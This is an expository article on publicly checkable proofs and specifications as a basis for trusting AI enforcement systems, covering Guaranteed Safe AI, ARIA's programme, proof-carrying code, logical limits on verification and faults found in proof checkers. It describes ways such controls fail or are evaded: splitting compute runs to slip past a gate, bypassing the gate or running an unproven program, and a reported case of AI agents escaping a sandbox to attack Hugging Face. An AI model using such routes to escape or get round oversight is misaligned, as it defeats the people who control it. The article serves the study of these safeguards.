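# Publicly checkable proofs and specifications as a basis for trust in AI enforcement

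## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI enforcement means using an AI system to detect, block or prevent conduct that a rule forbids, especially the dangerous development or use of AI. Such a system might monitor how data centres use their chips, refuse to start certain computations, or stop an AI agent from carrying out a plan. The operator is whoever runs the system and could alter it. An outsider is anyone the system affects who has no control over it and no reason to trust the operator.

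Outsiders have reason to fear a system strong enough to stop every dangerous project, because its operator could also use it for its own benefit. The operator could exempt its own laboratories, add a rule aimed at a rival, or copy the trade secrets that pass through the monitor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could enforce rules on their own use, and they concede that a worldwide regime of this sort "would have significant potential for abuse". A neutral overseer is also hard to find. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), warns that there may be no body that all parties to an international agreement would allow to look deeply into their AI programmes.

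Some researchers therefore propose that the operator publish its rule in a formal language, together with a mathematical proof that the enforcement system obeys the rule. Anyone could then check the proof by machine. How much an outsider could learn from the check depends on exactly what the proof is about.

### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes under the name davidad, proposed an ambitious version of the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Dalrymple asked how to build an AI system that would help to end the "acute risk period" ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could build or misuse an AI with results humanity would never recover from. Dalrymple wanted a stopgap to hold off catastrophe while people worked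 out the deeper philosophy of what AI should aim at.

The design separates three jobs that a single opaque network might otherwise do together. In modelling, AI services build a description of the world from scientific data and help people express what they want. In planning, a search looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well according to that description and those wishes. Acting comes last and happens in real time. The separation lets people read the description and the wishes before anything acts on them. The planner can stay opaque because a separate algorithm verifies its output. AI guesses can speed up that algorithm without affecting its correctness.

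After a bargaining procedure picks a policy, the stakeholders review reports on what the policy would do and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy it, by weighted majority or by some method that a weighted majority prefers. The founding coalition could limit the policy's term to some number of decades. In a footnote, Dalrymple mentions an opening phase in which the agent builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", which gives an idea of how much power the vote would hand over.

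Two of the plan's hypotheses matter most here. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can train a purely descriptive model of the world that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and that a group of humans can understand this model as well as they understand existing science. The model would be a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when nobody knows which one describes the world. The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that there is a list of features of possible futures, each intelligible to humans, that keeping all of them near zero would make existential safety highly probable, and that doing so is feasible. If that is right, the designers need a formal definition of the worst harms rather than a complete theory of human values. Dalrymple's optimism on this point came largely from attempts by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant to formalise boundaries,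 roughly the line between a living thing or an agent and its surroundings.

The remaining hypotheses are that formal verification of trained policies will become feasible soon enough for a sufficiently strong coalition to prefer this route, and that agents with a time limit will not entrench themselves. Dalrymple called all of the hypotheses plausible and added that if one proved false, this would show before deployment, so the project would simply fail and do no further harm. That assurance is harder to accept for the deontic hypothesis than for the others, because if the list leaves out a serious harm, the proof still succeeds and nothing raises an alarm. The design includes AI services that search for futures people would abhor even though they satisfy the list, but this search protects only against those it finds.

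davidad also raised an objection to the use of formal rules at all: people judge formal statements badly, even ones a few hundred lines long. The reply was that informal judgement is inconsistent too, and that laws, which are increasingly formal bright lines, seem to have done much to reduce harm. By March 2024 Dalrymple regarded the 2022 draft as largely outdated, and two documents of that year replaced it.

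### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, defines a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, this guarantee is a proof certificate that others can audit.

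Under the definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification and should, where feasible, err toward overestimating danger. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer.

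The paper argues against relying on tests alone because testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. The paper also points out that a developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. This point matters more to outsiders, because a clean test record proves little when the operator is the one under suspicion.

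Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale. World models start at level 0, which means having no model, and progress through black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts to descriptions verified against the laws of physics at level 4. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary. Specifications run up to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. A verifier at level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. The scales are independent, so a level-9 proof can rely on a level-1 world model, a simulator that nobody understands.

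The paper considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because finding a proof is vastly harder than checking one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, and people need to understand only those lines. The framework's political promise is that parties who trust each other very little could all use this kind of check to confirm that a system conforms to a rule they have all read. The paper compares this with nuclear treaties, which succeeded partly because each side could verify what the others were doing. The comparison is incomplete because a nuclear inspector visits the actual plant, whereas a proof concerns a mathematical object, and something else has to connect that object to the physical machine.

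### What became of the programme

The other document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), is the founding thesis of a public programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, backed the programme with £59 million and made Dalrymple its director. The thesis centres on the gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI agent's action through only if the action comes with a valid safety proof. The programme would demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

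Dalrymple's larger hope was that the programme would give rivals a reason to cooperate. In a simple game-theoretic model, Dalrymple supposed that rivals expected such systems to need about 30 years of research before they could end the acute risk period, and to earn only 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Under those assumptions, no rival wants to cooperate. A successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, making it a rational choice for rivals to wait together. Part of the bargain was that systems guarded by gatekeepers would one day defend humanity against rogue AIs.

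In November 2025, ARIA abandoned an £18 million machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains the decision. Frontier models had beaten expectations several times in a row, so the abilities the project was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for modelling and proof.

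ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in fields like energy, for a reason that bears directly on AI enforcement. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's home page, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme had meant to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. Once developers sell equally powerful AI through such services, customers have little reason to accept more restricted access.

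Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Ammann had helped to shape the programme from the start, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely and that the programme would work on society's resilience instead. ARIA now invites teams, on a rolling basis, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate red team attacks the software.

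The programme has kept the mathematics and set aside, at least for now, the international bargain it was meant to support. In the second thesis, Ammann acknowledges that a proof is worth only "as much as the set of parties willing to act on it", and that a party that did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

### Specification, proof, checker and trusted base

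To see how the terms fit together, suppose a hospital pump must never give a patient more than 10 millilitres of a drug per hour. A nurse types in a rate *r*. If *r* is 10 or less, the program sends *r* to the motor; otherwise it sends 10.

The specification is the sentence "for every *r*, the delivered rate is at most 10", written in a formal language. In the world model, the motor delivers exactly the rate it receives. The proof has two cases. If *r* is at most 10, the motor receives and delivers *r*. If *r* is greater than 10, the motor receives and delivers 10. The two cases cover every number the nurse could type, which no series of tests can do.

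A proof certificate is a file that sets out the argument step by step. A proof checker reads the file and accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The kernel is the small core of the checker that applies those rules. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. The result doesn't depend on whether an honest engineer, a liar or an AI system wrote the certificate.

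The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the real pump but that the proof does not establish. It includes the checker, the compiler that turned the program into machine code, the chip that runs it, the world model and the specification. The world model can be wrong about the motor. If the motor can deliver up to 2% more than the program commands, a patient may get 10.2 millilitres even though the proof contains no error, so a careful engineer would cap the rate at 9.8. The specification can also leave out something important, since a program that always sends 0 satisfies it but gives the patient none of the drug.

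### A gate on a computing cluster

The same terms apply to the example that the following sections use throughout. An operator runs a cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together, and has promised to start no large training job without a licence. A program called the gate receives every job and either starts it or refuses it. Let *C(j)* be the amount of computation in job *j*, counted in single arithmetic operations, and let *L* be the limit. The rule reads:

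*For every job j: if the gate starts j, and j is a training job, and C(j) > L, then j has a valid licence.*

A licence is a file digitally signed by a licensing authority. The operator publishes the rule, the gate's source code and a proof certificate showing that the code obeys the rule. The outsiders include a rival state, a company that was refused a licence, and the public.

The example simplifies one in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, where Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages a data centre, keeps out unauthorised applications and respects legal caps on computation. Their world model for this case includes "cryptographically secured hardware", so the security of the hardware is an assumption.

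The design by Petrie and colleagues is the closest real proposal. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly documented processor, which could require an unexpired licence for any computation above a threshold. In Dalrymple's original, more ambitious vision, these devices would enforce an agreed set of rules fully automatically and report nothing to anyone. The report judges that vision probably infeasible, at least at first, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and many safety properties still lack a precise definition. Nobody could justify trusting a device to be flawless before it had been widely used, so early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The cluster gate would also need inspections, but it would not have to detect intent, because its rule refers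 only to amounts of computation, a type of job and signatures.

The hardware is also some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, reports that no one has built a prototype of a related scheme in which several parties must each sign before a training run can start.

An outsider who has checked the gate's proof still has three questions. The first is whether the cluster is running the program that the proof covers. The operator could publish that program and run a different one, or route some jobs around the gate over another cable.

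The proof also depends on its model, which treats each job separately. A developer can therefore cut a run of 1.1 × *L* into eleven jobs of 0.1 × *L*, and the gate will start them all, as specified. Petrie and colleagues would attach to every intermediate result a signed receipt for the computation behind it, so that the total carries over from job to job. They leave open how to stop people from disguising computation as training data. Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proven over *n* steps deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37%.

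The last is about fairness. Somebody chose *L*, and somebody decides who gets a licence. If the authority signs only for the operator's friends, the gate still works according to its rule in every case, and the proof is still valid.

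## What a public proof lets outsiders check, in theory

The idea of trusting a proof without trusting its author predates the debate about AI. It comes from the practical problem of how an operating system can safely run code from a stranger.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, some applications ran much faster if they could place small pieces of their own code inside the operating system. A bug or malicious instruction in such code can corrupt everything else on the machine. The operating system could check every memory access, which slowed the code down, or it could accept only code digitally signed by somebody its owner trusted. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, offered an alternative they named proof-carrying code.

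The operating system publishes a safety policy that formally defines what each machine instruction does and which parts of memory a program may read or write. Anyone who wants to install a program must attach a proof that it obeys the policy. When the package arrives, the operating system computes from the code the logical formula that must be proved, then checks that the attached proof establishes it. If somebody altered the code in transit, the formula will normally be different and the original proof will not establish it. An altered program can pass the check only if it also obeys the policy.

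Necula and Lee tried this on four packet filters, short programs of 8 to 47 instructions that select which network messages an application receives. Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it didn't need help with a fact of arithmetic. Checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C code, and they say a programmer who distrusts the published version can easily write another.

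Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, a suspicious recipient can ignore who wrote it. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) contrasts this with signatures. A signature shows only who produced a program, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. A recipient who checks a proof needs to trust only the checking program and the soundness of their own policy.

Outsiders to AI enforcement are in a weaker position than Necula's recipient. The recipient writes the policy and runs the code on a machine it controls, so it knows what the rule is for and which program is running. In AI enforcement, the operator writes the policy and runs the code. A rival state that downloads the gate's code and certificate can repeat the check as well as an operating system could, but it did not choose the rule and cannot see which program the cluster is running.

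### Proofs written by AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the scheme to code and proofs that an AI system writes, though the AI may not write the checker. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs without knowing whether it means well. As evidence that checking is easy, they cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

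They then extend the idea from software to physical devices. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof of compliance. A "provable contract" would be a formal rule inside secure hardware, which would check compliance before a drone took off or a DNA synthesiser started work. A "provable meta-contract" would restrict how people may create or change the contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure. In the cluster example, the limit *L* and the list of licensing authorities would be terms of a contract, and a meta-contract might require several states to sign any change to them. Without some such protection, the operator could publish a proof for one rule and then replace that rule.

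Tegmark and Omohundro expect the verified systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for formal proof. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite them as code. In AI enforcement, a gate that counts operations and checks signatures can be ordinary code from the start, but a model that reads researchers' messages for signs of a forbidden project would first have to be translated into code, which nobody yet knows how to do at scale.

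Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no approach other than proof will work. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful enough AI may find. This is right in principle for a finite machine, because checking every reachable state is itself a proof. In practice, there may be far too many states to check. A gate with one kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power 8,192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A flawless gate could therefore lack any proof short enough to find, so the lack of a known proof does not show that the gate has a flaw.

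A proof that a machine cannot do something is about a description of the machine, and the machine may do things the description leaves out. The slogan that an AI "can't do what is provably impossible" therefore needs a similar qualification. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this, and one of their open problems is how to bound the error engineers make when they treat a physical device as a computation.

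### Five claims in one

An operator who publishes a proof and announces that the system is safe makes five claims. Publication helps outsiders check some of these claims much more than others.

| Claim | What publication lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound. | Run a second checker, or write one. |
| The program meets the specification in the model. | Check this directly, by running the checker on the certificate. |
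| The running system is that program. | Learn which program ought to be running, but not which one is. |
| The model covers the world. | Read the model and look for what it leaves out. |
| The rule is acceptable. | Read the rule and argue about it. |

For the first four claims, elementary probability gives a bound. Let ε be the largest chance of a violation that the proof allows within the model. In the cluster example, ε could be the chance that somebody forges the signature on a licence. Let a mismatch mean that the running system differs from the proven program. The chance that the physical system breaks its written rule then satisfies

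P(violation) ≤ ε + p(checker wrong) + p(mismatch) + p(model wrong).

If the checker, the match and the model are all free of faults, the chance of a violation is at most ε. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is at most the sum of their separate chances of being faulty. The overall chance of a violation is therefore at most ε plus that sum, whether or not the faults are independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 0.000001, that the checker is wrong with probability 0.0001, that a mismatch has probability 0.01, and that the model is wrong with probability 0.05. The sum is 0.060101, or about 6%, and ε makes up roughly one part in 60,000 of it. Reducing ε to zero would lower the sum only to 0.0601, whereas halving the chance of a wrong model would lower it to 0.035101. With numbers like these, spending more on the proof would barely lower the sum, while spending the same money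 on inspecting cables might lower it considerably.

The bound can be far too pessimistic, since many errors in a model are harmless. It also depends on who calculates it, because the chance of a mismatch is largely a judgement about the operator's honesty and how hard it would be to cheat. An ally of the operator might put that chance at 0.01, while a rival state might put it at 0.5, which raises the bound to about 55%. Both can run the same checker on the same file, see it accept, and still disagree about whether to rely on the system.

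The sum has no term for whether the rule is acceptable, because an unacceptable rule is not a way for the system to fail. If the operator set *L* just above what its own next model needs and just below what a rival's needs, the rival would have a fair complaint even if the gate followed its rule perfectly. Two people might agree on every fact about the gate and still disagree about the rule, and counting violations would not resolve their disagreement.

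Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, raises a separate difficulty, arguing from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. The cluster rule avoids this problem because it never mentions harm, but people must then decide, outside the formal system, whether the limit *L* prevents enough harm to be worth having.

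Kang and Kim (2026) use logic to reach a similar division in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. They name four conditions under which an accepted safety proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. The checker must accept only genuine derivations, and the theory it works in must be consistent. The mathematical definitions must express what people mean by safety. Finally, the schema, their term for the stipulation of which physical things the model's symbols stand for, must fit the deployed system.

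The first two conditions together amount to soundness as defined earlier, since a checker that applies its rules correctly is no use if the rules permit a contradiction. Kang and Kim explain why consistency is enough here. Suppose the theory proves that the gate never breaks its rule, but the gate breaks it on some input. Anyone can replay that run in finitely many steps, so the theory can also prove that the breach occurs. It would then prove a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so an assumption always remains. Outsiders still gain, because they accept one assumption that mathematicians have studied for a century instead of a new, unproved claim about every new program.

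The schema combines two of the five claims, that the running system is the proven one and that the model covers the world. Kang and Kim take their example from July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that its package registry, a server that supplies software, could only be used to fetch packages. In fact, the agents could also make the registry send requests of its own. A proof about the environment as the testers understood it would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

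Kang and Kim require less of the rule itself than outsiders need. Their condition on definitions is met if the formula really means "no escape". That is enough when a company builds a sandbox to protect itself, because the company wants no escapes. But a gate restricts other people, who may understand its rule and still reject it.

### The abstract program and the machine

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argues that verifying programs by proof rests on a confusion. In Fetzer's view, people can reason deductively about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which are causal models of those structures. Fetzer concludes that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, is "not even a theoretical possibility". A theorem about the abstract gate cannot prevent a failing memory chip from turning a 0 into a 1 where the real gate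 records that a job has no licence.

Computer scientists have replied that they never supposed otherwise. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that people who verify a secure system typically assume the underlying encryption is unbreakable. Someone must address every such assumption, but not always with a formal proof. Engineers can test memory chips, add error correction, or run three copies of the gate and compare their answers.

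Necula and Lee, for example, reasoned about an abstract version of a real processor, the DEC Alpha. The abstract machine checks each memory access and stops at a forbidden one, while the real Alpha performs no such checks. The proof shows that the checks would always succeed, so leaving them out makes no difference, provided that the abstract machine describes the instructions correctly. Necula and Lee omitted the processor's cache, timing and interrupts because a complete description would have been very complex and probably hard to trust. Any published model involves a similar trade-off, since fewer outsiders can read a model that covers more.

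Fetzer is right about what a proof alone can guarantee, and the mismatch and model terms in the bound are one way to express his point. His objection is less convincing as a reason to do without proofs, because a proof rules out mistakes in the program's logic for every input, which inspecting the hardware could never do, and leaves a list of physical assumptions that people can examine by other means. Critics in the 1970s worried instead that nobody reads proofs about programs the way mathematicians read one another's work. Machine checking largely answers that worry for the proof, since thousands of outsiders can repeat the check, but somebody still has to read the specification.

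### What logic rules out

Several recent papers use mathematical logic to derive limits on verification. They start from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the following short proof.

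Suppose such an algorithm existed. Assume that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, and let *Q* be a program that has it. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a *Q* that lacks it and the two verdicts below swapped.) To find out whether a program *M* halts on input *w*, we could write a program *N* that, on any input, first runs *M* on *w*, discards the result, and then does exactly what *Q* would do. If *M* halts on *w*, *N* computes the same thing as *Q* and has the property. If *M* runs forever, *N* never outputs anything and lacks it. Applying the algorithm to *N* would therefore show whether *M* halts on *w*, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

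The cluster rule concerns what the gate does while it runs, rather than a final output, so Kang and Kim use a slightly different construction. They let *Q* be a program that breaks the rule, so *N* breaks the rule if *M* halts and obeys it if *M* runs forever.

The theorem rules out any single algorithm that correctly sorts all programs as safe or unsafe. It leaves open whether someone can prove that a particular program is safe, and an operator who publishes one gate needs a proof only for that gate. Mathematicians similarly prove many theorems without having a general method for proving them.

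#### Why tests cannot settle the matter

Logicians use Π1 for statements that some checkable condition holds in every case, and Σ1 for statements that it holds in at least one. "The gate never breaks its rule" is a Π1 statement because it means that for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, the gate has not broken the rule after running on *x* for *s* steps. A passed test confirms this for only one pair of *x* and *s*, but a single failed test disproves the whole statement, so the attacker has a lasting advantage over the defender.

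Kang and Kim prove that no AI, however good, can choose tests so well that passing them all guarantees a program is safe. Any computable method of choosing tests, combined with any computable rule for when to stop, will pass infinitely many unsafe programs. A better AI will find more of the flaws within a given budget, but when it finds none, there may still be a flaw it has not reached.

This result counts in favour of public proofs, since even a test record that an outsider fully trusted would leave the next input open.

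#### Gatekeepers that judge other people's programs

The limits cause more trouble when an enforcement system must judge programs that strangers submit. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper with a finite rulebook that permits a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Such a rulebook is sound if it never permits an unsafe program. Pérez-Acle proves that every such rulebook that is sound fails to permit some safe programs, and shows how to write one down.

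The omitted program contains a copy of its own code, which is always possible in a general programming language. It searches for a certificate of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and it performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate exists, the program will eventually find it and act, so the rulebook allows an unsafe program to be certified and is not sound. A sound rulebook therefore allows no such certificate, and the program searches forever without acting. The program is then safe, but its safety cannot be certified under the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers, and each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its certifier.

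Programs whose safety is hard to check rarely arise by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found about 1.6% of them unsafe. Among the programs whose behaviour the simulation could settle, every unsafe one had performed the forbidden action by step 123, so a fairly short test would have caught it. Hard cases come from people who construct them on purpose. AI enforcement exists partly to stop such people, so the rarity of accidental cases is not very reassuring about the programs they might submit. It is more reassuring about the gate itself, because outsiders can refuse to rely on a gate if its operator has written it so obscurely that no proof is available.

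Some promises are even harder to certify. A company may want assurance that the gate never leaks its trade secrets and that every licensed job eventually starts. Someone who watches for long enough will see a breach of a prohibition like the cluster rule. But for secrecy and eventual response, Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every breach. For example, a licensed job that has waited for a year might still start tomorrow. A deadline makes the promise to start jobs checkable, because if the gate must start them within an hour, any longer delay is a breach. The company therefore has good reason to insist on a deadline in the published rule.

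Suppose a checker has to decide, for every possible program, whether the program will do something forbidden within its first *T* steps. To always be right, the checker must work on some programs for roughly as long as it would take to run them. This is because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, unless the checker takes so long that the program has no time left. Reading the code in advance can be faster only if the checker sometimes abstains or makes mistakes.

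Both results matter for the cluster gate because anyone can submit jobs to it. The gate cannot determine, for every submitted program, whether it trains a model. In general, the only reliable way to find out whether a job will exceed *L* operations is to run it that far. A provable gate therefore cannot depend on answering either question.

### A proof for one particular gate

It can avoid them by counting operations. Suppose the gate treats every job as though it might be training and controls a meter that lets jobs run in small batches of *k* operations. For each job *j* that has started, the gate records *u(j)*, the number of operations the job has carried out so far, and *v(j)*, which is 1 if the gate found a valid licence when the job arrived and 0 if it did not. Before each batch, the gate checks whether *v(j)* is 1 or *u(j)* + *k* is at most *L*. If neither is true, it stops the job.

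The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the beginning and that no step of the program can make false. Here the invariant is:

*For every job j that has started, v(j) = 1 or u(j) ≤ L.*

The invariant is true at the beginning because no job has started. After that, the gate can do only three things. When it starts a job, it sets *u(j)* to 0, which is at most *L*. When it allows a batch, it has just confirmed that the job has a licence or that the new total will be at most *L*, so the invariant remains true. When it stops a job, it changes neither record. The invariant is therefore true after any number of steps, whatever jobs people submit and in whatever order.

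A training job would violate the published rule if it used more than *L* operations without a valid licence. Such a job would have *v(j)* = 0 and *u(j)* > *L*, which the invariant excludes. For example, suppose *L* is 100 and an unlicensed job that has used 96 operations requests a batch of 8. The batch would bring the total to 104, so the gate stops the job at 96.

The argument fits in a few lines because each part covers a single step. No one has to list the possible states or follow any run to its end, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the proof is only about this gate. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) recalls that Turing used the method on a small program in 1948. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system together with its safety proof, rather than build it first and hope to prove it safe later.

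Making the gate provable means it will block some customers' programs that train nothing, such as an unlicensed weather simulation that needs more than *L* operations. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper must admit every required program and no forbidden one, but its designers can choose how many of the remaining programs it admits. If the operator has promised to run large weather simulations, using this gate would break that promise, and the designers must find some checkable mark, perhaps a separate kind of licence, to distinguish the simulations from other programs.

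The proof also assumes that *u(j)* counts every operation the chips perform, that nobody can forge a licence, and that jobs reach the chips only through the gate. An outsider can read these assumptions in the published model, but the certificate gives no evidence for any of them. A developer can still get past this gate by splitting a large run into smaller jobs.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

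An enforcement system that relies on advanced AI may change over time, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that no certificate can remain valid through such changes. The argument treats self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns each program into its successor. Assume that Φ changes at least one safe program into an unsafe one and never makes a silent program count as safe. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor will have the same safety status. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, because "keeps its status under Φ" is itself a property that some programs have and others lack.

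The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system which has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. A question that no algorithm can answer for every program may still have a provable answer for a particular changing system. If every new version of the cluster gate prints its version number on its receipts and is otherwise identical to the last, then what the gate computes never stops changing, but the same short argument proves that the invariant holds for every version.

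A more useful design would let the gate change in ways nobody has foreseen, provided that each new version comes with a certificate, which is a proof that it obeys the rule and follows the same update procedure. The current gate would install a new version only after the checker had accepted its certificate. If the first version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem can cease to apply to a system whose permitted changes are restricted in some such way, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement, and that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. He also warns of a dangerous interval if a new version starts work before its check is complete. The gate can avoid this by leaving the old version in charge until the checker has accepted the new certificate.

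Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The argument rules out weaker supervisors by defining a supervisor as something that sees only how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs. A proof checker examines the code and a proof that covers all inputs, so it can be far simpler than the program it checks. The argument applies to monitors that judge an AI by samples of its behavior. It also gives outsiders a good reason to reject any enforcement system that may rewrite itself freely after they have checked it.

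### When the model stays secret

The argument so far has assumed that the operator publishes everything. In an online discussion of Dalrymple's 2022 plan, one participant asked whether rivals might use its formal models to train more capable agents of their own. A contributor who had written an explanation of the plan argued that the models need not be public and probably should not be. The contributor agreed that secrecy would make it harder to coordinate internationally and to invite many researchers to help, but wanted some protection against the models being stolen or leaked online. The contributor thought open publication might be acceptable if training an agent in the simulation cost more than any other group could afford.

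The worry is reasonable for a plan as ambitious as Dalrymple's, which calls for a model of the world as good as existing science, because detailed models of chemistry and biology could help somebody design a weapon. The worry is much weaker for the cluster gate, whose model describes counters, signatures and cables, although the operator may still not want to publish its network layout.

Without access to the model, outsiders would have no complete statement to give to the checker, so they would again have to take somebody's word for the one claim that publication had let them check directly. They also could not look for what the model leaves out. The published rule would lose much of its meaning, because the model defines the rule's terms. A reader who does not know what the model counts as an "operation" does not know what the limit *L* forbids. The collective deliberation that Dalrymple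 and colleagues call for is hardly possible when people are not allowed to look up what those terms mean.

A partial remedy is to show the model to a few inspectors whom the rival parties have chosen together. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors instead of the operator, which may be an improvement, but the checking would no longer be open to everyone. Another partial remedy is cryptographic. The operator could publish a short digital fingerprint of the model, so that it could not change the model later without detection, and then give a zero-knowledge proof that a valid certificate exists for the model with that fingerprint. This would assure outsiders that the program meets its specification in some fixed model, but not that the model resembles the real cluster. The proof would still be valid if the hidden model left out a second cable that bypasses the gate in the real cluster.

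## Tests of the proof checkers

A certificate is worth checking only if the checker never accepts a false proof. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is a program for writing formal proofs, and its built-in checker is called the kernel. Until the summer of 2026, people who worked with Lean mostly took for granted that the kernel never accepted a false proof. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), for instance, used AI systems to prove cryptographic code correct in Lean, and reasoned in May that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof.

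A single fault in a proof checker can do great damage, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every other statement. Anyone who can make a checker accept one contradiction can make it accept any statement, including the claim that a rigged gate obeys its rule.

### AI searches for faults

In March 2026, Stérin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for such faults. They found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and two in an independent checker for Lean. They found none in Lean's official kernel.

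That clean result was only a passed test. Four months later, in July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in the official kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the fault only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put in it, so an outsider who compiles the operator's proof is running the operator's code.

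Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. It exports the proof from a sandbox as plain data and compares the theorem proved with a trusted copy of the statement. Rute (2025) had outlined the idea on Lean's discussion forum, for cases where one party writes the statement and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. The fault Hulin reported did not affect comparator, but the next fault did.

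### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

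On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

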